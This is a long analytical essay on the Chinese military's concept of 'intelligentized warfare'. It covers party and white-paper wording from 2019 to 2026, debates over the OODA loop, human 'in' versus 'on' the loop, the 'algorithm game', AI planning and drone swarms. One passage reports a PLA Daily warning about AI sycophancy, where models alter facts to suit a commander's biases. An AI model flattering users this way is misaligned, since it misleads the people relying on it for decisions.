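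The 2019 white paper was the first in the series to apply "intelligentized" to war itself, in the clause 智能化战争初现端倪 ("intelligentized war is showing its first signs", translated as "on the horizon" in the official English). Yatsuzuka concluded that the PLA had reached some consensus on preparing for such a war. In *中国军事思想中“智能化战争”概念的兴起* (2026), a paper on the rise of the concept, Huang Kun of Wuhan University's school of economics and management thinks the clause was carefully drafted to acknowledge that intelligentized war exists while playing down its urgency.

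Both readings can be right, because a committee can agree that a change has begun and disagree about how soon it will matter. Lieutenant General He Lei, a former vice president of the Academy of Military Science, was less cautious in a PLA Daily article on 8 August, two weeks after the white paper. Its title was "智能化战争并不遥远" ("Intelligentized war is not far off").

The National Defense University's 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* gave intelligentized warfare more space than earlier editions had, and Huang says it discussed the subject more systematically than any of them. Drawing on Wuthnow, he adds that the book urges the navy and other services to quickly adopt intelligentized equipment. He contrasts this bold academic text with the more cautious strategic guideline.

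His own summary of the book makes it sound much less bold. What it describes as the "advanced stage" (高级阶段) of joint operations is "multi-domain integrated joint operations" (多域一体化联合作战), in which forces coordinate across space, computer networks, the electromagnetic spectrum and the cognitive domain. The first feature on the list is information dominance. A few paragraphs later Huang writes that the theorists had defined *intelligentized war* as the advanced stage of joint operations, which is a different claim. Elsewhere he places the book among the writings that treat intelligentization as an added dimension of informatization. On that evidence the textbook and the guideline were closer together than his argument needs them to be. (He also credits the book to the Academy.)

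On 29 October 2020, a Central Committee plenum adopted the Recommendations for the 14th Five-Year Plan. The Recommendations used the military phrase 加快机械化信息化智能化融合发展, "speed up the integrated development of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization", which turned the three stages into tasks to carry out at the same time. This suited a force that still had old tanks to replace and services that struggled to share data. It also meant the party did not have to say when one stage would end and the next begin. The five-year plan that the legislature approved in March 2021 made the subject part of the state's own planning.

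### The congress of 2022

In his report to the next party congress, in October 2022, Xi told the PLA to "study and master the characteristics and laws of informatized and intelligentized war" (研究掌握信息化智能化战争特点规律). In 2017 he had used "intelligentized" to describe the development of the armed forces, and now he applied it to war. He also called for faster development of unmanned intelligent combat forces (无人智能作战力量).

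The phrase 信息化智能化战争 has no word for "and" between its two adjectives, so it could mean two kinds of war, or one kind that is both informatized and intelligentized. English translators have to choose, though "informatized and intelligentized war" keeps some of the ambiguity. The second meaning would fit the view of Li Dapeng and others that AI is a kind of information technology. Either way, an instruction to study a kind of war is milder than an instruction to prepare for it, and PLA strategists are careful about the difference.

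### The documents of 2025 and 2026

The government's 2025 white papers on national security (May) and arms control (November) are less useful for tracing the idea than its 2019 white paper, because only the 2019 paper was a general survey of defence policy. The clearest recent wording is in the party's planning documents.

The party adopted its proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan in October 2025, and the legislature approved the plan on 12 March 2026 (Shi Yucen and Sun Pengcheng, *奋进“十五五”，阔步新征程*, Xinhua, 2026). The plan calls for new types of combat forces to be developed on a large scale and for the PLA to 加快无人智能作战力量及反制能力建设 ("speed up the building of unmanned intelligent combat forces and counter-capabilities"), according to the military passages quoted by the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN in *无人智能成军工装备核心方向* (2026). Xi's 2022 report called for unmanned intelligent forces but did not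 mention countering an enemy's. Planners who had watched several years of drone warfare in Ukraine could be expected to add counter-capabilities.

One of the civilian chapters in the outline of the plan (2026) is on the supply of computing power, algorithms and data, the same three things that PLA writers say an intelligentized force needs.

Xi chaired a Politburo study session on defence modernization on 30 July 2026. Sun Zheng, from the commission's strategic planning office, gave the lecture. According to Xinhua's Chinese report, *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十七次集体学习时强调* (2026), Xi then called for wider military use of unmanned intelligent technology, further work on the networked information system, and steps to 逐步构建智能化军事体系, "gradually build an intelligentized military system".

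The word here is "gradually" (逐步), whereas the party used "speed up" in 2017 and 2020. The change may only reflect the larger goal, since a whole military system takes longer to build than a few programmes. But the wording doesn't suggest that Xi thinks a rival is about to win the next war with better software. In the same passage, he called combat power the test of whether modernization had succeeded.

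Xinhua's English report, *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026), mentions the goals for the PLA's centenary in 2027 and the aim of "decisive progress" in modernization, but not AI or unmanned systems. It is very short and omits most of what Xi said, including his remarks on corruption, so there is little reason to suspect concealment. "Decisive" here refers to progress towards the 2035 modernization target, not to AI deciding wars.

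Cao Ergang, Zhou Baoyan and Sun Bing (2026) never use the word 智能化 in *“决定性进展”的关键一程*, PLA Daily's explanation of the five-year plan, published on 9 October. They could evidently write an official explanation of the PLA's next five years without intelligentized war as its organizing idea. They do describe how war is changing, with attacks spreading from physical destruction to digital paralysis, cheap attrition displacing domination by advanced weapons, and supply chains becoming targets alongside the weapons and sensors at the front. They want officers to study these changes in the winning mechanism. Their example of bad modernization is the American M10 Booker, a light tank planned at 35 tonnes that reached 42 before the Pentagon cancelled it in 2025.

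Other writers in the same newspaper disagree about how far the change has gone. In August, *探析智能时代军事训练变革特点* (2026), an article on training, described technology as still pushing war towards intelligentization. On 1 October, *军规先于算法* ("military rules before algorithms", 2026) repeated the white paper's phrase that the first signs of intelligentized war had appeared (初现端倪). Seven years had passed since the white paper, a period that included the release of ChatGPT and most of the war in Ukraine. Official phrases stay in use long after the facts behind them have changed, so the repetition is weak evidence of what the author thinks of current technology.

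Two articles from the end of November are bolder. Zhang Xicheng (2026), in *在智能化赛道上奋勇争先*, compares preparation for intelligentized war to a quiz in which every contestant must answer and the first to press the buzzer has the advantage. He thinks recent conflicts have begun to show the power of intelligentized warfare. He also complains that some units with new intelligentized platforms still plan as if for mechanized war, and he says equipment whose data don't connect is just a high-tech ornament. These complaints are better evidence of the state of the PLA than the quiz comparison, which readers abroad tend to quote.

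The next day Xia Wenxiang and Gao Youbin (2026), in *提升智能化条件下战略管理质效*, wrote of having entered the "era of informatized and intelligentized war" (信息化智能化战争时代), pairing the two terms as Xi's 2022 report did. They want military planning and resources to be managed with shared data, fewer layers of command and continual adjustment. The title's phrase "under intelligentized conditions" (智能化条件下) echoes the "under informatized conditions" of the 2004 guideline. A future guideline might well use such a formula, but for now it is the wording of two essayists.

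### Whether the strategic guideline changed

A move to intelligentized war would show in two elements of the guideline: the "basis of preparations for military struggle" (军事斗争准备基点), which is the kind of war the PLA must be ready to fight, and the "main form of operations" (基本作战形式), which is how it expects to fight. The basis changed in every revision from 1993 to the one that introduced "informatized local wars", which Huang dates to 2014.

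Around January 2019 PLA Daily and other publications began to refer to a "military strategic guideline for the new era". The 2015 white paper had called it the guideline "in the new situation". Yatsuzuka infers that the commission probably adopted a new guideline at about that time, and thinks it was written "with intelligent warfare in mind". As support, he cites an article on winning "control of intelligence" (制智权) by Wang Peng, a deputy chief of staff in the Eastern Theater Command. The article shows that a fairly senior officer was thinking about the subject, but doesn't establish what the guideline says.

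Huang holds that in 2019 the basis was still winning informatized local wars and the main form was still integrated joint operations. He relies on a 2023 article in which Joel Wuthnow and Taylor Fravel, an American scholar of Chinese strategy, found limited change and saw the new name largely as political ritual. For the two elements, Huang's footnote cites the 2019 white paper rather than the guideline. Neither he nor Yatsuzuka has seen the guideline's text.

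Huang is probably right. The white papers of 2004 and 2015 announced the PLA's new task in the guideline's own terms, so if the guideline had moved to intelligentized war in 2019, that year's paper should have used a similar formula. It has only one clause about the first signs of such war. It would also have been odd for the commission to order preparation for intelligentized war and for the party congress to tell the PLA three years later to study it.

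It is harder to judge whether the guideline has changed since 2019. The government has published no comparable survey of defence policy that would show a change, and the commission could have revised the guideline in secret after the 2022 congress, where Xi called for innovation in strategic guidance. Still, the Academy expert who spoke about the new glossary in November 2026 would have had little reason to keep the word "informatized" if the commission had replaced it. The PLA is probably still under orders to prepare for informatized war, and plans to use AI to fight it better.

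### Huang Kun's three tracks

Huang attributes this to theory, strategy documents and equipment moving along separate tracks at different speeds (三轨异步). A theorist who publishes a bad forecast risks little and can correct it in the next article. The commission risks much more, because training, organization and budgets all follow from a guideline, so it waits for proof. Meanwhile, engineers test ideas in scattered projects, and the ones that fit existing units advance fastest. Huang calls this arrangement "conceptual buffering" (概念缓冲) and thinks it protects the PLA from relying entirely on one idea that turns out to be wrong.

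He finds the same pattern in three earlier changes:

- **1985.** Scholars began studying limited border wars after the invasion of Vietnam in 1979, while the guideline still assumed an early, large and nuclear war. The army resisted a change that threatened its size. Deng Xiaoping overrode it, cutting a million troops.
- **1993.** The Academy held seminars on the Gulf War within weeks of its end, and the commission approved a new guideline in January 1993.
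- **2004.** Wars in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq all pointed the same way, and new Chinese fighters, destroyers and radar aircraft were entering or close to entering service. The guideline confirmed an agreement that already existed.

On this account, the war in Ukraine has not had the effect of the Gulf War because its lessons are mixed. AI helped Ukraine find targets faster and cheap drones changed the fighting at the front, but jamming defeated many of the drones, and artillery and manpower still mattered greatly. Huang adds that the PLA judges every new idea by how useful it would be in a war over Taiwan, which favours modest aids to existing plans. The army also has reason to fear unmanned forces. Huang scores each service's interest in intelligentization, giving the army minus five and the highest score to the Strategic Support Force, which ran space, cyber and electronic warfare. Xi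 dissolved that force in 2024.

The record of 2015 to 2026 supports part of this. Pang and the AlphaGo seminars came before any party text, and the guideline appears not to have changed. The five-year plan fits particularly well, because the party has committed more confidently to unmanned forces, which it can buy and count, than to a view about the form of war.

Xi's 2017 phrase came before most of the writing on intelligentized war and encouraged much of it, so some of what Huang describes as free exploration by scholars was commentary on an instruction from above. His count of terms in PLA Daily, meant to show "intelligentized" overtaking "informatized", is also unreliable. He searched for the exact phrase "informatized war", but for the newer idea he accepted any paragraph that contained both "intelligentized" and "war". The looser search would find more articles even if writers used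 the two terms equally often.

It is also hard to tell prudent buffering from ordinary delay. The PLA's guideline could still refer to informatization simply because the PLA has not finished it. Huang recognizes this problem and proposes that buffering has become obstruction if the commission stays silent for longer than the scholars took to agree. He says theory leads by two to six years in every case, but he also puts the gap in 1993 at half a year. He measures that half-year from the point at which scholars agreed, as he does the present gap of five to six years, which starts from a consensus in 2020 or 2021.

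If the scholars' discussion began with the articles and seminars of 2016, they took four or five years to agree, and the commission has now been silent for slightly longer than that. Under Huang's rule, that would count as obstruction, though he leaves the question open. But his chronology of official texts ends with the 2021 five-year plan, so it omits the 2022 congress report, which contains Xi's instruction to study informatized and intelligentized war. If that instruction counts as a response, the party leadership responded within about two years of the scholars' agreement, about as quickly as it did after the Gulf War.

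## Winning by faster decisions

Chinese military writers most often say that AI would win battles by speeding up decisions. In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025), a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, reviewed about 370 articles on military theory that PLA Daily printed in 2023. He found that 132 of them dealt with the military use of AI, and he identified four main uses. Decision-making was the most common, with 40 articles, followed by unmanned weapons with 27, the cognitive domain with 14 and battlefield awareness with 10.

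The argument builds on the OODA loop. Suppose one side completes the loop in ten minutes and the other in an hour. By the time the slower commander acts, the faster side has acted six times, and his order fits a situation that no longer exists. The same thing happens the next time he goes through the loop. He could lose this way even if each of his decisions was sensible when he began to make it.

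In their November 2026 article on how AI changes commanders' thinking, 张 and 孟 say that "lagging response" was normal in earlier wars, meaning that the battlefield often changed before a force could find a target, judge the enemy's intention and reach a decision. They expect an intelligentized force to avoid this by working on all these steps at once and by predicting the enemy's next move.

A side can also gain by slowing its enemy's decisions, since only the difference in speed matters. The Jamestown Foundation's *A Smarter Battlefield?* cites Chinese researchers Shen Shoulin and Zhang Guoning, who want the PLA to damage the enemy's understanding of the battlefield as well as improve its own.

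### From sensing to strike

An article in PLA Daily (解放军报) of 18 March 2021 divides a precision strike into finding and identifying a target, tracking it, hitting it and assessing the damage. AI would first help find the target. Many unmanned scouts of different kinds would cover the blind spots of existing reconnaissance, and algorithms would match their reports with material from the open internet to identify the target and predict where it will go. The article credits big-data analysis with finding Osama bin Laden in 2011. This is a poor example of faster targeting, because public American accounts give most of the credit to years of work tracing his courier.

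The next step is to work out what the reports mean. A writer in PLA Daily of 11 February 2020 contrasts informatized operations, which have a "human in the loop", with intelligentized ones, which have "data in the loop" (数据在回路中). The writer expects the two sides to compete first for control of data, because intelligentized operations depend on its flow. Machines would take over most of the data cleaning and sorting that staff now do by hand, and powerful computers would connect reports that mean little separately. For example, a radio intercept, a radar contact and a satellite photograph might together show that a destroyer has left port.

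The commander then needs a plan. In 张 and 孟's account, the system quickly lists the possible plans and estimates each one's chance of success and its cost. PLA Daily itself has pointed out a weakness in this step. Liu Zhen (2026) reports in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* that the newspaper called for action against the "severe threat" of AI models that alter facts to suit their users' biases. A commander who already believes the enemy will land in the north could get a plan based on that belief within seconds. Staff officers might have taken an hour, but one of them might have told him he was wrong.

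The last steps are strike and assessment. In *人工智能重塑现代战争指挥保障体系*, a 2026 PLA Daily article on AI and command, Li Jianping and Ji Fengzhu of the PLA's National Defense University describe the old method of strike as slow because orders pass down level by level and each operator controls one machine. They expect armed forces to load the rules of an operation into the weapons beforehand, so that a group of drones can divide the work and fill gaps when some are lost. Assessment used to come after the attack, once people had studied photographs. Li and Ji want it to happen during the attack, so that forces can use the result of one shot to correct the next.

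The benefit of faster decisions depends on how much of the delay occurs in headquarters. If commanders take 30 minutes to decide on a missile strike and the missile flies for five, cutting the decision to three minutes makes the whole process more than four times faster. If an army brigade spends ten hours planning a move and 20 hours on the road, cutting the planning to one hour makes the process only 1.4 times faster. AI should therefore speed up missile strikes far more than the movement of armies, and an invasion of Taiwan would need both.

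### The figures from 1991 to 2020

Li Shihua, Zhang Zhichang and Cao Xinhu gave figures for the shrinking loop in PLA Daily on 18 May 2021. Their article lists the new challenges that intelligentized operations would create. The ratios in the last column are calculated from their figures.

| War | Length of the OODA loop | Reduction since the previous war |
|---|---|---|
| Gulf War, 1991 | about 3 days | |
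| Kosovo, 1999 | about 3 hours | 24-fold |
| Afghanistan, 2001 | 19 minutes | 9.5-fold |
| Iraq, 2003 | 10 minutes | 1.9-fold |
| Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020 | nearly real time | no figure |

Between 1991 and 2003 the loop became 432 times shorter, halving about every 16 months. At that rate it would have reached a tenth of a second by 2020, far less than the flight time of any missile. So the trend could not have continued, and the gains were already shrinking by 2003.

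The paper gives no source for the figures and does not say what starts or ends the period each one measures, so they may not measure the same thing. Three days is roughly how long the American-led coalition took in 1991 to plan and carry out a day's air attacks, while ten minutes is more like the time from spotting a single target to bombing it. A force can have both cycles at once. If the list switches from one to the other, much of the 432-fold reduction comes from the change of measure.

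The figures also don't show what AI contributes. The loop had already shortened to ten minutes by 2003, 13 years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, mainly because of networks, satellites, drones and guided bombs. Azerbaijan's drones were quick in Karabakh because each one carried both the camera and the missile. A Chinese defence-industry expert cited by Kania similarly separated AI from earlier technology, calling the era of machine-based information-gathering and analysis "OODA 2.0" and a later stage that AI would bring "OODA 3.0".

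The figures therefore fit better with the view that two civilian scholars in Beijing, Jia Zifang and Wang Dong, present in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* (2020). They agree that AI accelerates the "Boyd cycle", their name for the OODA loop, but they think it does so within informatized war, by giving an existing system more capable units and a more flexible network. They call the result "informatized war based on intelligent units".

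The list also gives the loop only for the American-led or better-equipped force, not for the Iraqis, Yugoslavs or Taliban, although the argument is about relative speed. All the wars were one-sided in other ways too. The coalitions of 1991 and 2003 controlled the air and had much better weapons, so it is impossible to tell how much their speed helped.

A slower side can still protect its forces by hiding and moving. In another article on the same newspaper page, Lu Feng and Liu Zhichao recall that the Yugoslav army hid its equipment in mountains and forests in 1999 and, by their figures, kept more than 80 per cent of its fighting strength through 78 days of NATO bombing. They advise Chinese units to attack and then scatter before the enemy can complete one OODA loop. Against such units, a faster loop helps only if it lets the enemy strike before they move. If a missile launcher stays in one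 place for 15 minutes, an enemy with a 19-minute loop will miss it and one with a ten-minute loop may hit it. Cutting the loop from ten minutes to one gains nothing more unless the launcher's crew learns to leave sooner.

A short loop did not decide the longer wars. American forces had their 19-minute loop in Afghanistan in 2001, but the Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021, three months after the article appeared. Fast targeting probably helped to break the Taliban's army in 2001, but it could not make an Afghan government last. The figures are some evidence that speed helps a force win battles, but not that it brings lasting dominance.

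### The battlefield singularity

Chen Hanghui's 2016 article on a battlefield "singularity" (奇点) took the argument to its extreme. The word comes from mathematics and physics, and futurists use it for the moment when machines advance too fast for people to follow. Kania explains the military version as the point when AI has made decisions and operations too fast for the human mind to keep up with.

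What happens to the human commander then? Military writers distinguish three arrangements:

- **In the loop** (人在回路中): the machine cannot act until a person approves.
- **On the loop** (人在回路上): the machine acts by itself, and a person supervises and can stop it.
- **Out of the loop**: the machine acts without a person who could realistically intervene.

A supersonic missile flying just above the waves may come into a warship's view only half a minute before it hits. An officer who has to approve each defensive shot may run out of time. If the system instead fires unless he stops it, he has a small chance to prevent a mistake. When several missiles arrive together, he may have the authority to stop the system but no practical way to use it.

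According to Kania, PLA thinkers expect the singularity to move commanders from "in the loop" to "on the loop", where they would keep ultimate authority without taking part in each decision. Machines would do most of the fighting while people planned and supervised. Chinese engineers had already used the distinction between "in" and "on" the loop in a patent for a system that lets one operator control several drones.

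American writers have had much the same idea. Zweibelson (2023), in *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, describes people moving from in the loop to on the loop as machines become faster. Scharre, in *Hyperwar*, also uses "singularity" for a kind of war too fast for people. Kania thought the PLA might be more willing than the US armed forces to take people out of the loop, but she doubted that it had reached a consensus and did not expect full autonomy soon. Consistent with her caution, Iida reports that PLA writers expected joint decision-making, with commanders and AI complementing each other, to become the main method.

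The PLA's command habits could make it either more or less willing to delegate decisions to AI. Senior Chinese commanders tend to keep decisions for themselves, and they have used new communications to bypass intermediate headquarters and direct small units, a practice called "skip-echelon command" (越级指挥). Kania suggests that AI might attract leaders who distrust their subordinates. The same leaders might also refuse to hand control to a machine. The Communist Party has an additional reason to refuse because it insists on commanding the army, and recent purges are unlikely to have made Xi more willing to delegate.

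The need to move people out of the loop will arise task by task, and for some tasks it may never arise. "Singularity" is a misleading word for this change because it suggests that people will fall behind everywhere at the same time. Shipboard missile defence was already highly automated when Chen wrote. Planners choosing which airfields to attack tomorrow have hours for discussion, and leaders deciding whether to start a war usually have days or longer. Chen's idea is persuasive for missile defence, electronic warfare and fights between drones, but much weaker for a campaign, which is slowed by ships, fuel and politics.

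### Li Minghai's "algorithm game"

Li Minghai's "algorithm game" (算法博弈) is about the quality of decisions as well as their speed. He introduced it in two articles in early 2019, the first in PLA Daily on 15 January. The Jamestown Foundation called him an analyst from the newspaper, but *The “Algorithm Game” and Its Implications for Chinese War Control* (Wang and Dotson, 2019) identifies him as a senior colonel and deputy director of a centre for war and crisis response at the National Defense University. His ideas therefore came from an established military teacher, but they were not official doctrine.

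The word 博弈 means a game in the sense of game theory, the mathematics of contests in which each player's best move depends on what the others do. Wang and Dotson trace Li's phrase to algorithmic game theory, a field that combines this mathematics with computer science. Li used the phrase for the contest between algorithms that several PLA writers expect. He thought this contest would replace the informatized one between whole systems of sensors, networks and weapons. He wrote that superiority in algorithms leads to superiority in the war.

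Li wrote that the side with better algorithms could forecast events and devise the best way to fight. He expected quantum computers to produce new plans as fast as the enemy's situation changed, so that the enemy's own plans would keep failing. He gave few details of how this would work. The Jamestown Foundation noted that he offered no concrete steps toward his "cloud brain", which would connect every unit to shared machine intelligence.

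Wang and Dotson connect the algorithm game to an older Chinese idea, "war control". The Academy of Military Science's 2013 textbook uses the term for the ability to adjust the intensity and scope of fighting to serve a political purpose. Under the textbook's four limits, a war must not threaten the country's survival, cause crises at home and abroad at the same time, fundamentally damage the economy or prevent China from reaching its development goals. Within those limits, PLA theory treats escalation as a tool that a precise enough commander can use safely.

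War control requires the PLA to direct its own forces and to narrow the enemy's choices by destroying particular weapons and information systems and predicting how the enemy will respond. Wang and Dotson say this is still an ideal beyond human ability. They suggest that Li's algorithms might seem to offer it, because they are meant to provide a clear picture, a forecast and an immediate adjustment, but say nobody knows whether AI can manage it in a chaotic battle.

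The algorithms would have to predict both the movements of enemy forces and the decisions of enemy leaders. Suppose China sinks one American ship to persuade Washington to stay out of a war over Taiwan. An algorithm might predict fairly well where the other ships will go, using data on their speed, fuel and past patrols. But war control depends mainly on predicting whether the president will withdraw or bomb Chinese ports, which is much harder. There are very few past wars between nuclear powers to learn from, and the president may not have decided yet.

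Speed could even make a conflict harder to control. A limited attack works as a signal only if the other government has time to see that it is limited. Takagi found warnings in the 2023 PLA Daily articles that military operations could move too fast for political leaders and cause a crisis to escalate by accident. An earlier PLA Daily article, published on 7 May 2020, said that shorter decision times would increase the temptation to strike first. Li's algorithm game does not solve this problem well, because the speed that helps a commander in battle leaves less time for the people who have to end the fighting.

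The phrase has spread beyond Li. Chang Chih-wei, in *淺談中共「兵棋推演變革」*, an article in a Taiwanese navy journal, says the PLA has rebuilt its wargaming around data and the algorithm game. He names two decision systems, 戰顱 ("war skull") and 先知 ("prophet"), which he says compress the OODA loop and fill in missing information. This worries him because Taiwan's navy plans to survive the first attacks by hiding its forces. He proposes feeding the Chinese systems bad data and decoys, which, if they work, would lead the faster Chinese system to attack the wrong places sooner. He also proposes giving Taiwanese commanders AI of their own and more freedom to act without waiting for orders.

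### Three phases of planning and the lesson of Go

By 2023, large language models had given PLA writers a more practical idea of how headquarters could use AI. Takagi found a three-phase forecast in that year's PLA Daily articles. In the first phase, AI improves decisions that people make. For example, a commander could use a model trained on past wars to find earlier battles that resembled his own. In the second, the commander gives guidance and the model writes the reconnaissance plan, the fire plan or the whole operational plan. In the third, AI runs the process from planning to combat and dominates battlefield decisions.

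Parts of the second phase already exist, though not necessarily in China. Li and Ji describe Marichka, a system that Ukraine introduced in 2026. It compares the two sides' forces, marks possible losses and draws several courses of action on a map for brigade and regimental staffs. The commander still chooses the target, the time and the forces. In a more modest project, Japan's defence ministry has hired Fujitsu to develop a set of AI agents to advise commanders, with a budget of about 100 million yen and completion planned by 2028.

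The argument for the third phase is that AI might well surpass most commanders, since it had already outscored more than 90 per cent of candidates in the American bar exam and 99 per cent in a biology olympiad. After that, according to the argument, only another AI could defeat it. The argument also draws an analogy with Go. AlphaGo had learned from human games, but a later program, AlphaZero, became stronger by playing only against itself. On this reasoning, a military AI could likewise master future wars without studying past ones.

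This last step would be very attractive to the PLA because its lack of recent combat experience would no longer matter. But the step depends on war being like Go in the ways that made AlphaZero possible.

The rules of Go are fixed and complete, so a computer can simulate the game exactly, and a move that wins in simulation also wins in a real match. A simulated war follows rules that programmers have written, based on guesses about how well a missile works or when a unit will flee. A program that plays millions of simulated wars becomes very good at winning under those rules, even where the guesses are wrong. If its designers assumed that Taiwan's government would surrender after three days, for example, the program will learn to win in three days by relying on that assumption.

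Go players can also see the whole board. Li Shihua and his co-authors say in the PLA Daily article that gave the OODA figures that commanders will face incomplete intelligence, uncertain boundaries of confrontation and unclear rules of engagement. AI can sometimes cope with hidden information, since by 2019 programs had beaten leading players at poker and at StarCraft, a computer war game. But those games, like Go, have fixed rules and allow unlimited practice. In war, the lack of practice is a harder problem than hidden information, because nobody can fight Taiwan's defenders a million times to find out what works.

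A bigger difference between Go and war is that Go players take turns, so a player who thinks ten times faster gets no extra moves. In the OODA argument, the faster side wins because it moves more often. AlphaGo won because its moves were better. Its victory is evidence that machines can judge some complicated situations better than people, but it doesn't show whether a shorter loop helps.

The analogy works for some smaller military problems. In an American contest in August 2020, an AI program beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. It could practise endlessly because the physics of flight is well understood, and the simulation gave it exact information about the other aircraft. Assigning interceptors to incoming missiles and routing supply trucks are similar problems. PLA writers have good reason to expect AI to surpass people at such tasks, and an army that is better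 at many of them may well win more battles. But each task needs a good simulation or plenty of data, and success at one doesn't show that a machine can command a war.

### Optimal and satisfactory plans in 2026

Two articles on AI and command in *China Military Science* reached foreign readers in August 2026. Bloomberg reported on them, and InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site, summarized its report on 25 August. Сизов gives a fuller account. In one article, Major General Zhu Xiaoqian calls for the PLA to collect huge amounts of combat data and display the battlefield in real time. Algorithms would then produce optimal plans, and AI would automate decisions as events happen. The other article, by a group of scholars, proposes a more limited role for AI, in which people and machines decide together and algorithms help commanders process information and develop their plans.

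Zhu's position is close to the third phase of the 2023 forecast, and the other article's is between the first and second. The two articles appeared in the same journal issue, so the PLA's leading theorists evidently hadn't settled how much of the loop to automate.

In November, 张 and 孟 challenged another part of the argument, the search for the best plan. They think a commander in earlier wars could often pick the best of several plans because there was less to consider, but that in intelligentized war the best plan keeps changing while the staff looks for it. They therefore argue that a commander should aim for a "satisfactory solution" (满意解) instead of an "optimal solution" (最优解), and choose the plan that adapts best. The American economist Herbert Simon made a similar argument about business decisions in the 1950s and called this approach "satisficing".

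Suppose a plan to attack ships in a harbour has an 80 per cent chance of success if they are still there and 30 per cent if they have left. The staff is 90 per cent sure they are there, so the overall chance is 75 per cent. Two more hours of planning would raise the first figure to 90 per cent and leave the second unchanged. But by then there is only a 40 per cent chance that the ships have stayed, so the overall chance drops to 54 per cent. A rough plan with a 60 per cent chance wherever the ships are would now be better than the more detailed one.

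This is a more convincing case for speed than the claim that the fastest side always wins, because it explains when a quick decision is better than a careful one. It also implies that a careful decision is better when the situation changes slowly. 张 and 孟 also want commanders to stop looking for certainty about what the enemy will do and to distribute their forces according to the probability of each threat. They write that the advantage goes to the side that estimates those probabilities more precisely and acts more calmly under uncertainty. On this view, a slower staff could beat a faster one if its estimates were more accurate.

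Reliable probabilities are hard to get. A program can learn from hundreds of tests how often a missile hits, but it has no comparable record of what an American admiral does when China attacks his fleet. An enemy can also distort the estimate by leaving decoy ships in the harbour. 张 and 孟 want algorithms to filter out "noise" before the commander sees the data, but a filter could easily discard an odd report that would have exposed the decoys.

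The PLA writers Li and Ji wrote in October 2026 that AI had grown from an auxiliary tool into the core of command support. They take their two main examples from the American and Israeli war with Iran. The United States used a system called AMORPHOUS to coordinate different types of drones in reconnaissance, jamming and strikes. Israel, according to press reports they cite, had broken into Iran's network of traffic cameras years earlier and used AI to learn the movements and routines of Iranian officials, which helped it kill them. Li and Ji also write that the United States was adding AI agents to Maven to search public sources.

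Li and Ji conclude that the speed of processing and distributing intelligence determines how fast a force can get from finding a target to hitting it. They want the PLA to move data faster between all parts of an operation. They describe the common foreign model as one in which AI assists and a human makes the final decision. They warn that when algorithms assess the results of attacks, the algorithms' speed multiplies the harm from a mistake, so they ask for human checks and a clear record of who was responsible.

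The Israeli example is better evidence for the value of long preparation than for faster decisions. The final attack may have been quick, but it depended on years of intelligence collection against known people in a known city. The PLA could use the same method against Taiwanese leaders, whose offices and homes are in fixed locations. It would be much less useful for finding American submarines in the Pacific, where China could not rely on sources such as city traffic cameras.

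*A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025) compares wars to scientific experiments, which can support a shared idea of how war works or produce results that don't fit it. The Iran war was a poor test of decision speed because the American and Israeli air forces were far stronger than Iran's and would probably have hit most of their targets even with slower planning. A proper test would need two forces of similar strength, one of which made decisions faster. Li and Ji do not claim that AI decided the outcome of the war, and their evidence would not support that claim.

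## Winning by unmanned forces and by influence on the enemy's mind

Many PLA writers expect AI to change what does the fighting, as well as how fast headquarters make decisions. Iida found broad agreement among them that unmanned systems would take the leading role on the battlefield. Li Fenglei of the China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, a state-owned missile maker, calls this "machine-led warfare". In his account, people withdraw to the rear, where they set strategy and direct the campaign, while machines carry out the tactics at the front.

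### Cheap machines in large numbers

Pollpeter and Kerrigan found four kinds of unmanned operation in the 52 articles they studied: a single machine working alone, a "Trojan horse" that hides near its target, a swarm (蜂群), and a mothership that carries smaller machines to the fight. The Chinese writers discussed swarms most often. One of them, in the party newspaper Study Times, predicted "wars of attrition of swarms", in which thousands of cheap machines would exhaust an enemy's expensive defences.

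Iida cites a 2019 PLA Daily article in which Chai Shan made the case for drone swarms by comparing them with precision missile strikes. Chai argued that drones cost less than air-to-ground missiles, that scattered machines are hard to hit, and that a swarm can lose some of its members and still finish the mission. By contrast, an air force that loses one of its few radar aircraft loses much of its view of the battle.

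Suppose a warship can shoot at 20 drones in the time they take to reach it, and hits nine times out of ten. If 20 drones attack, two get through. If 60 attack together, the ship still stops only 18, and 42 get through. Tripling the number of drones multiplies the number that get through by 21. PLA writers often claim that swarms turn quantity into quality, and this is the simplest sense in which they are right. The effect occurs even if the group has no intelligence, as long as the drones arrive at the same time.

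In *关注无人精确毁伤作战*, a PLA Daily article of 29 October, Wang Jun and Yan Zhensheng (2026) explain how to make such numbers affordable. They want designers to use mature commercial technology, leave out everything not needed for scouting, jamming or striking, and build with interchangeable modules and 3D printing. They say commanders should then send the machines into the most heavily defended areas and accept losing them to open a gap in the defences.

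Some writers in the CNA sample thought cheap robots would let weak countries "even the odds" against strong ones, and that wars would become more likely as a result. Cheap drones could help or hurt China. The PLA might use them to wear down a stronger American fleet, but in a war with Taiwan it would be the stronger side, and the defenders could use them against its crowded landing ships. China's advantage in drones comes more from its factories and supply chains, which produce most of the world's small commercial drones, than from AI.

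PLA writers disagree about whether a force should rely on large numbers. Li Minghai, who introduced the "algorithm game", expects AI to make each unit so effective that a force will need fewer of them. An army that followed Li would buy a small number of very capable machines instead of the huge numbers of simple ones it would buy if it followed Wang and Yan.

PLA writers also value machines for places where people can hardly work, such as the deep sea, outer space and the polar regions. Takagi found PLA Daily articles from 2023 that proposed challenging a superior navy by using groups of autonomous vehicles to control the deep sea and attack ships from below. An unmanned vehicle could wait on the seabed near a strait for weeks. But radio hardly penetrates seawater and sound carries little data, so the vehicles could exchange very few messages. The deep sea may therefore be better suited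 to machines that lie in wait than to large groups that have to coordinate.

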